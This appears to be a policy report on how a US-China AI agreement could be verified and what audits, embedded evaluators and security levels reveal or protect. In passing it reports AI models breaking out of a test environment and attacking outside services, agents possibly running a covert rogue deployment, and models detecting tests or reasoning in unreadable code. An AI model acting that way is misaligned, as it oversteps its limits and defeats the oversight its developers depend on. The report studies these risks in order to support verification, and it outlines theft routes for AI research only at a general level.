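# Open and secret AI research under an agreement between the United States and China

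## What an agreement between the United States and China would have to check

An agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence would cap how fast or how far the two leading AI powers develop it, and each would check that the other kept to the cap. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted fairly detailed proposals. A recurring problem is that a government checking on a rival's AI research has to learn something about that research, and what it learns may be worth copying.

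The systems at issue are *models*, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A model consists largely of numbers, called *weights*, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In *training*, developers use computers to adjust the weights over enormous quantities of text and other data until the outputs are good enough. Training can produce a new model or change an existing one. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A company may spend months training a model and then sell inference to millions of people. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

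Training and inference both run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in datacentres. *Compute* means those chips and the time they spend running. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. A model's quality depends on compute, data and *algorithmic insight*, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. A new insight can let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. It is also much harder to guard than a datacentre, because a researcher can simply remember it.

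### Limits without trust

A government that slows its own AI development while its rival carries on may lose a military and economic contest. If neither slows, both may build systems that nobody can control. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Sheehan (2026) writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. In one case in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A government that takes such cases seriously can prefer a limit on both countries to a race and still refuse to slow down first.

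A promise does not solve this, because if each side expects to gain by cheating while the other complies, each will also expect the other to cheat. Sheehan calls trust between the two powers unrealistic at this point, and most people who design AI agreements make the same assumption. They look for terms that a government could accept even if it assumed that the other side would cheat whenever it could. Such terms depend mainly on detecting violations. Detection need not be perfect, but it has to come early enough for the injured side to respond, for instance by resuming its own development, and it is of little use once the other side has finished training the forbidden model.

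Each state would check the other, and the state doing the checking is called the *verifier*. The verifier would have to establish where the other state's chips are, what those chips are doing, and which research is under way.

Chips are the easiest of these to track. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to one of the proposed agreements, gives the reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and China's Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Most of the finished chips are in datacentres that use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and inspectors can use sales records to find many of the others.

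Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chip can do training one hour and inference the next. An agreement that capped training but not inference would need a way to tell the two apart inside the datacentre. Even that may not be enough, because AI models do a growing share of AI research, and a model that designs experiments and writes code is doing inference. A datacentre that never trained a model could still do a large amount of AI research.

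Research matters to a verifier because it changes what a given number of chips can do. A cap on compute that keeps dangerous models out of reach today may not do so after a few more years of algorithmic progress. Alexander argues that once someone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's hardware, agreements without trust become impossible, since anyone might be hiding a few machines. So even a verifier who knew where every chip was and what it was used for would have reason to ask what the researchers had discovered. The host has the most to lose from answering that question, because a description of a new training method may help a rival far more than a count of chips would.

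### What the two governments have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The White House's list of results from the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), includes Boeing aircraft and beef but does not mention AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to an announcement by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

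Xi's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September produced the firmest text so far. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel between the governments for AI incidents. The next session of the dialogue is due in November. The White House's wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, instead of "AI".

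Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the AI dialogue between the United States and China is meant to protect both countries from the risks of AI and to prevent misunderstandings, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He said direct channels would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

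The agreed wording does not open either country's research to the other. It provides for no inspections, requires no declarations of chips, and sets no limits that anyone could check. Each government learns through an incident channel only what the other chooses to report, so it cannot use the channel to catch a breach.

The talks could still yield information. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Sheehan writes that an American official cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that a risk is getting serious attention, but that a long conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. This falls well short of verification, and he does not claim otherwise. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are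 probably impossible for now and recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the two exchange some methods. Even this limited exchange could disclose dangerous knowledge, because knowing how to test a model for a dangerous ability can be close to knowing how to build that ability in. He would therefore have the two sides share mainly what adds much more safety than capability.

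Political events in November gave little sign of anything stronger. Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on the 19th, amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the summit there, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Five days later, the commentator Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Such requirements would apply only to models that developers intend to release.

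### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that their companies are close to fully automating AI research, that such automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good way to deal with those risks.

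IFP assessed the letter and found the claim about automation uncertain but supported by evidence. For example, in one open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar five to seven days. The claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument. "Pacing" is also a vague term, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have supported it, perhaps partly because it commits them to little. IFP proposes a narrower meaning, in which governments would identify the automated research activities most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff towards new applications or safety work.

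A threshold of that kind works between rivals only if each can see when the other has crossed it, and the equipment for this has so far only been proposed. IFP wants American agencies and companies to prototype verification technology, build a fully verifiable datacentre, and use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to lengthen the American lead. If the United States did both, a Chinese negotiator might reasonably be unsure which policy reflected its intentions.

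### Plan A

Also in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published one of the most detailed designs for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, co-wrote it. The plan is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on how its parts would work. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

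The authors allow themselves one convenient assumption, that the American government makes only good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests, even if that means trying to thwart the United States. The authors still find it plausible that China would sign. Alexander summarises their reasoning as being that Chinese leaders share many of the American worries about speed and disruption, and that an enforced tie would suit China because it is behind.

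The agreement begins with the two states taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them into licensed datacentres that the other side's auditors may enter. Monitoring equipment there would let each government see what the other was doing; Alexander estimates that it is one to two years from being ready. The authors estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, they assume that a government has hidden all of the remaining 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that such a *hidden project* would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This figure determines how long the agreement can safely last.

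Today's companies would keep training models in the monitored datacentres, under a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling together and by the same amount, then stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. The following years would be spent making AI reliably safe, with those models doing much of the work, before anyone built something stronger.

Any arrangement for disclosing research under this plan has to meet three requirements:

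- *Verification without trust.* Both governments must be able to see how the other's compute is being used, well enough to confirm compliance without relying on anyone's word. This is a requirement about governments. It does not by itself give the public, or rival companies, a view of anything.
- *Weights secure against states.* Model weights must be safe from theft by a foreign intelligence service. A leak would speed up hidden projects and make misuse easier. The authors do not regard either result as necessarily fatal, but they think this level of security will probably become indispensable once models match top human experts.
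- *Continued public access to frontier models.* People outside the companies must be able to go on using the most advanced models, since direct use tells them more than test scores or a general description would. To reconcile this with secure weights, the models would run in guarded datacentres that accept requests from outside and send back only outputs.

These requirements leave open who may read the research itself. The authors consider four answers:

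- *Total research transparency*, the option they favour, would make nearly all frontier research visible to the public at once, but not the model weights.
- *Filtered transparency* would keep research inside guarded sites, with auditors from both states present and redacted reports coming out.
- A *sealed programme*, which they call "algorithmic security", would confine research to sites that neither people nor findings may leave.
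- A *halt*, which belongs to an alternative they call Plan S, would ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute.

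## What it means for research to be transparent to a verifier

The AI Futures Project's options differ mainly in who may read the research, but a verifier also needs timely access and permission to report what it finds. Even an inspector who can read everything cannot stop a forbidden training run if the access comes a year late, or warn a government about the run if the findings must stay secret.

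Research, in this sense, takes in most of what goes on in an AI laboratory: code, training data, experiments that failed as well as those that worked, and the plans and conversations that determine what the staff try next. How transparent it is to a verifier depends on five questions:

- *Who sees the research?* The audience may be a single auditor, a team from the other state, rival companies or the whole public.
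- *What do they see?* A summary of results gives away far less than the code, the data and the records of failed experiments.
- *How soon do they see it?* Access may come during a training run, after it, or only when the model is on sale.
- *May they ask unplanned questions and run their own experiments?* If not, they learn only what somebody thought to prepare for them.
- *May they speak about what they find?* Auditors may be free to tell the public, only their government, or nobody, and they may or may not be free to show the evidence.

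A programme can do well on some of these and badly on others. If a company published all its code two years late, everyone could see it, but too late to act on it. In a sealed programme, auditors living on site could watch experiments as they happened and question the researchers, but could report almost nothing to their governments. The governments would have to trust the auditors. Two governments could therefore both promise "transparency" and expect quite different things.

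Whether research is transparent also depends on who the verifier is, since a laboratory can be open to its own government but closed to a foreign one. The agreement depends on what the other state can see, whether through its own auditors or because the research is public.

### Weights, papers, test access and verifiability

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run the model and train it further. It does not show how the developer made the model, which experiments failed, or what the developer is training now. A company could release every model it finished and still keep its research secret. Under total research transparency, developers would disclose their research except for a few things, including the weights.

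Papers contain only what their authors chose to report, usually after the work is over, and a reader cannot require another experiment. They also tend to lack practical detail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies study their rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how others handle problems such as monitoring, but that these documents rarely go deep enough to be as useful as they could be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has had more access to AI companies than almost any other outside group.

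Outside evaluators have often had access only to the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere. A government in breach of the agreement would also not hand over the forbidden model to a state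 verifier for testing.

A rule is verifiable if one side can establish whether the other is keeping it, and this does not always require seeing the research. Under a halt, inspectors could check declared chips and visit sites without reading any code, and cryptographic checks may be able to confirm facts about a computation while hiding its contents. If a rule is vague, even seeing all the research may not be enough to check it. For example, many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before answering. An inspector could read all the training code and still be unable to tell whether a company had done so, because "too much" is not defined. Cotra finds most of the companies' claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove.

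### Degrees of access for auditors

The United States and China have no auditors in each other's laboratories, so the nearest evidence comes from private evaluators whom American companies have let in. Their access comes in roughly five degrees, from least to most:

| Kind of access | What the evaluators see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model's behaviour shortly before release | Little sign of how the company made the model or uses it |
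| Reviewing a company's risk report | The company's own argument, with some unpublished material | The company chooses what to argue |
| Questionnaire to several companies | Internal models and written answers | The evaluators fix their questions in advance |
| Embedded assessment of limited scope | Selected models, records and staff, on site | The company decides on requests for more |
| Employee-like access | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | The company can redact what the evaluators publish |

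A reviewer of a risk report can find a bad argument and get it changed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating AI research. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated. It is much harder for a reviewer to find a danger that the company left out altogether.

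### The Frontier Risk Report

The questionnaire in the table is from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI systems inside the leading companies could escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific unpublished information, such as how each company used those models. They judged it plausible that AI agents inside these companies were both able and motivated to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works on its own without any human knowing.

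This gave outsiders a great deal to see, but it left little room for unplanned questions. Cotra, who ran the process, recalls that METR had to structure its argument about risk first and then write questions to fill it in. Each question needed an obvious link to *misalignment*, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. For instance, METR could ask whether any model's design let it reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, instead of in English. All four companies said they did not use such designs. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have raised concerns that nobody had thought to ask about.

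Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, which METR received as formal statements. The companies could also redact anything they had shared. This took months, and until it was finished, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When more colleagues could discuss it, they raised considerations that were new to the group. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. In METR's first exercise inside a company, a single employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and had to keep his own manager from guessing how it was going.

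Cotra is not neutral, since wider access would help METR do its work, and she favours open research partly because she expects it to produce better rules. But the blind spot comes from the method, so a treaty inspector with a fixed list of questions would have it too. Suppose the agreement capped training, and a laboratory then found a way to get the same gains from inference. An inspector who asked only about training runs could get truthful answers for years without learning of the discovery.

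### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not just publish its evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can.

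*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives six METR researchers access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

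METR had been working inside the company before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there from 12 August, interviewed about fifteen staff, and put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge. On 5 November it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

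In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its estimate but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and outsiders have no way to find out whether one would.

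Anthropic could redact any non-public information here, a broader right than in the terms it announced in October. The narrower right might not have led to much more disclosure, because the list of protected categories includes model architectures.

The access let METR disagree with Anthropic. METR staff read a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

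Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

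An agreement could make the same distinction and let auditors tell their own governments what they may not tell the public. This would solve less between rivals than it does for a parliamentary committee. Anthropic withheld the evidence because it could speed up other developers, and a Chinese auditor with METR's access could pass it to developers in China.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside assessors. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved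 partway through training.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR is to set its own priorities and devise new searches and experiments as it goes. It can therefore follow up unexpected findings, which it could not do with the Frontier Risk Report, but only within this one training run.

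Apollo Research has the broadest subject. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' methods of aligning and controlling them. The team will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

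Apollo has also agreed not to publish information that rests on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule guards against hearsay and misunderstanding, but it also means that an employee's warning might not reach the public without OpenAI's agreement unless Apollo can find other proof.

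Transluce has published the most exact terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought, many transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see *safety case* documents, which set out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce takes no payment and states that its access is not "employee-like".

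OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, though the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A state verifier could not accept the same restriction on what it reports to its own government, because unreleased models matter most to a US-China agreement.

Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

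Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers employee-level access in September. Safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but under an arms control agreement, a similar delay before auditors could report home would use up the time the other state has to respond.

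The companies agreed to all these arrangements voluntarily, but a treaty auditor would need rights that the host could not withdraw after an awkward finding. Good access also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. In an agreement between states, acting on findings is a matter of enforcement, and a research programme could be fully transparent even if the verifier took no action.

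### An inspector with a one-word report

An inspector from one state could be allowed to read any file, question any researcher and order any experiment in the other state's laboratories, but be allowed to report home only "compliant" or "not compliant".

The host would find yes-or-no verdicts attractive because each carries only one bit of information, too little to convey a training method. The protection weakens if the inspector's government can keep choosing new questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a series of carefully framed questions could reveal real detail about a model's design. The host would therefore want the rules fixed before inspections began. It would also have to worry about what the inspector remembered after going home.

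Whether a report of "compliant" is enough for the verifier depends on the rule. If the agreement bans training runs above a certain number of calculations, the inspector compares two numbers, and that one word gives a government that trusts its own inspector most of what it needs. If the agreement requires that a model be safe enough, the inspector has to make a judgement on which experts disagree. A careful inspector and one whom the host had fooled could both report "compliant". Cotra argues that when evaluators come out of a company with only a high-level judgement, it is very hard for anyone else to tell whether they investigated well.

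If the inspector reports a breach, the host can deny it, and the accusing government has no evidence to show its allies. That government also cannot tell whether the inspector found a small overrun or a secret weapons programme, which call for very different responses.

A correct verdict of "compliant" can also leave a government badly informed. Suppose the host's researchers discovered how to get the same results with a tenth of the compute. They could then stay under a compute cap that no longer limited them much, and the inspector would know this but be unable to report it.

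Negotiators could relax the restriction without disclosing everything. They might add a verdict of "unable to determine", or let the inspector show the full evidence to a joint panel in confidence, as Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's committee. The panel could then settle disputes about the facts, though a few more people would know the host's methods.

### A log too long to read

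A laboratory could record everything its researchers and AI models do, publish the record online immediately, and let anyone read it, discuss it and question the staff about it. Judged by the five questions, this laboratory would be almost perfectly transparent, except that nobody could read the record in time.

The AI Futures Project would cap the flow of information out of research datacentres at about one megabyte a second, to stop anyone smuggling out model weights. Even at that rate, up to 86.4 gigabytes could come out each day. If all of it were plain English, at about six bytes a word, that would be about 14 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words, so keeping up would take about 120,000 full-time readers.

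A laboratory could hide a forbidden training run in a public research log without falsifying anything, by describing it accurately in dull technical language among thousands of permitted experiments. If the run took three months and the verifier needed four to find it, the agreement would have failed even though the breach was on public record the whole time. For a verifier, how soon research becomes transparent therefore has to mean how soon someone understands it well enough to act.

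AI systems could do much of the reading, and the AI Futures Project expects outsiders to use them this way. The verifier would then depend on how well those systems spotted a disguised experiment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of Anthropic's new evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

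The right to ask unplanned questions helps more here than a longer log would. An inspector could ask which ten jobs used the most chips in the past week, have the staff explain each one, and rerun part of any job whose explanation did not fit. A few people could do this in a few days without reading most of the log.

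## What secrecy protects: model weights, algorithms and data

An inspector who can question staff and rerun jobs will learn some of the host's secrets, and how much the host loses depends on which ones. An AI company's three main secrets are the weights of its models, the algorithmic insights behind them, and the data and practice tasks it trains them on. These differ in size, what a thief can do with them, and how well locks and guards can protect them.

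A model's weights form one large file, which a thief with enough chips can use immediately. But the file holds only that model, and it loses value as better models appear.

An algorithmic insight may be short enough to state in a sentence. Someone who steals one does not get a working model, and the insight is of little use without chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief later trains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before publication could have made all its later models far more usable.

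Datasets are usually larger than weights. Training environments, the simulated tasks on which models are trained, can also be large because each may include its own software and files.

The AI Futures Project proposes capping data leaving research datacentres at about one megabyte a second. This would greatly slow the copying of weights and datasets but barely slow the leak of insights, which take up far less space. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take nearly 12 days to copy out, using the whole allowance. A dataset of ten trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read, would take about 15 months at four bytes a token. A page describing a new training method would take a few thousandths of a second.

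A rival can also get useful data without stealing it. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on outputs that any customer can request from a stronger model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that distilling the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of data. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion. The essay offers a guess, based on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. Plan A would keep frontier models available to the public, so securing the weights would not stop distillation.

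### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a new model design or a better way to clean data, concern the main training run. Others concern inference or *post-training*, the stage that adapts a trained model to its uses and takes less compute than the main run. The definition leaves out weights, raw datasets, chips and anything already public.

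These categories overlap. A method for cleaning data counts as an insight, although the cleaned dataset does not. Someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind them, so a company that wants to protect its insights has to guard its weights as well.

RAND's team lists six properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect or how much a thief would want it:

- *Size.* One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
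- *Access.* The more employees need an insight for their work, the more of them can leak it.
- *Medium.* An insight may sit in code, documents, slides and people's memories all at once, and each calls for different protection.
- *Observability.* Outsiders can infer some insights from how a product behaves, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.
- *Transferability.* A technique that works across many models and kinds of hardware is worth more to a thief than a specialised one.
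- *Shelf life.* An insight stops being an advantage when something better replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how large or hard to steal it is. Their main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time and carried a running memory forward. The transformer drops that memory and lets each word draw directly on the others, which also suits chips that do many calculations at once.

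That description is two sentences long and leaves out a lot of engineering, but a competent rival who overheard it on the phone or at a party in early 2017 would have known where to look. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that at the scale of 2023 training runs, the change from the older design to an early transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance about 350-fold. A company could therefore secure its largest codebase and still lose a more valuable idea through a conversation.

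### How insights leak

RAND's team held a workshop in May 2025 to find out how thieves might steal insights. Twenty experts took part, ten in San Francisco and ten remotely in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases. The experts judged which methods of theft attackers of different abilities could use and which defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of judgements to see where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

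The result is a catalogue of 44 routes in nine categories. Six of the routes are new, and the rest come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The categories are:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing that system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI;
- human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources;
- gaining access to data or networks by surveillance and similar means;
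- gaining physical access without permission;
- attacks through suppliers.

The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people. An employee who is not a spy may still leak an insight in a casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts also thought even amateurs could use several of the other routes, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

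Such scoring helps decide what to worry about first, but it does not measure how often insights leak, what share of them would escape, or how likely a given defence is to hold. The team combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings and converted them into a five-point scale. A high score for a route therefore means that many experts thought it feasible, and is weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. The full scores are missing from the appendix the report cites for them, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed.

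The choice of experts may also have affected the result. Three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence attacks and most of the others in some branch of security, but only one had expertise in AI research. Backgrounds clearly influenced some answers. Experts from intelligence work mostly considered advanced physical protections, such as soundproofed rooms, essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. The finding about human sources is still believable without the scores, because a person can leak an insight in conversation if it is short enough to explain that way.

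### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five levels of protection to five classes of attacker. Each level includes the protections of all lower levels and builds on the corresponding measures for model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of computers and networks for intrusions |
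| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, sharing only with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, staff screening, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, separate encryption for each compartment, close monitoring of staff |
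| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities, government-vetted staff, separate suppliers for different compartments |

The central idea, *compartmentalisation*, is to divide research into separate areas so that no single leak reveals everything. RAND illustrates it with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. At level 1 she can open the recipe herself. At level 2 she asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary. At level 3 the summary leaves out the techniques and passes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5 she does not know who works on the recipe,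 and her summary arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule.

Levels 1 and 2 resemble good practice at an ordinary technology company. Level 3 starts to slow research down. At level 4, staff would work without Wi-Fi, leave their phones outside some rooms and be searched on the way out. They would have to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and submit publications for review. Those in sensitive roles would have to take holidays, so that a stand-in might notice anything irregular. Staff could work remotely only from approved offices.

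Level 5 would end remote work on insights, and some staff might have to live on site. People in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one of them, which is awkward because researchers in this field often need to combine ideas from several areas. Even with these measures, one "could plausibly" say at most that level 5 stops most top-priority operations by the strongest states. Preparing for level 5 could take years and might need government help.

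Level 5 of RAND's framework is meant to defend against attackers like the United States and China. It restricts the protected insights to people whom a single country has vetted, with no routine sharing with foreign governments. A laboratory that let the other state's auditors read its research could not meet that standard. It could still guard its weights very strictly, because an auditor can study a model without taking a copy of the weights. The framework allows a company to choose different levels for weights and insights, and an agreement could do the same.

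### How fast algorithms improve

RAND's team cites an estimate that new insights halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold. More recent estimates vary widely.

At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives an estimate of about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold. The estimate Tadepalli considers most relevant, about 3.2-fold, measures how fast the inference compute needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen.

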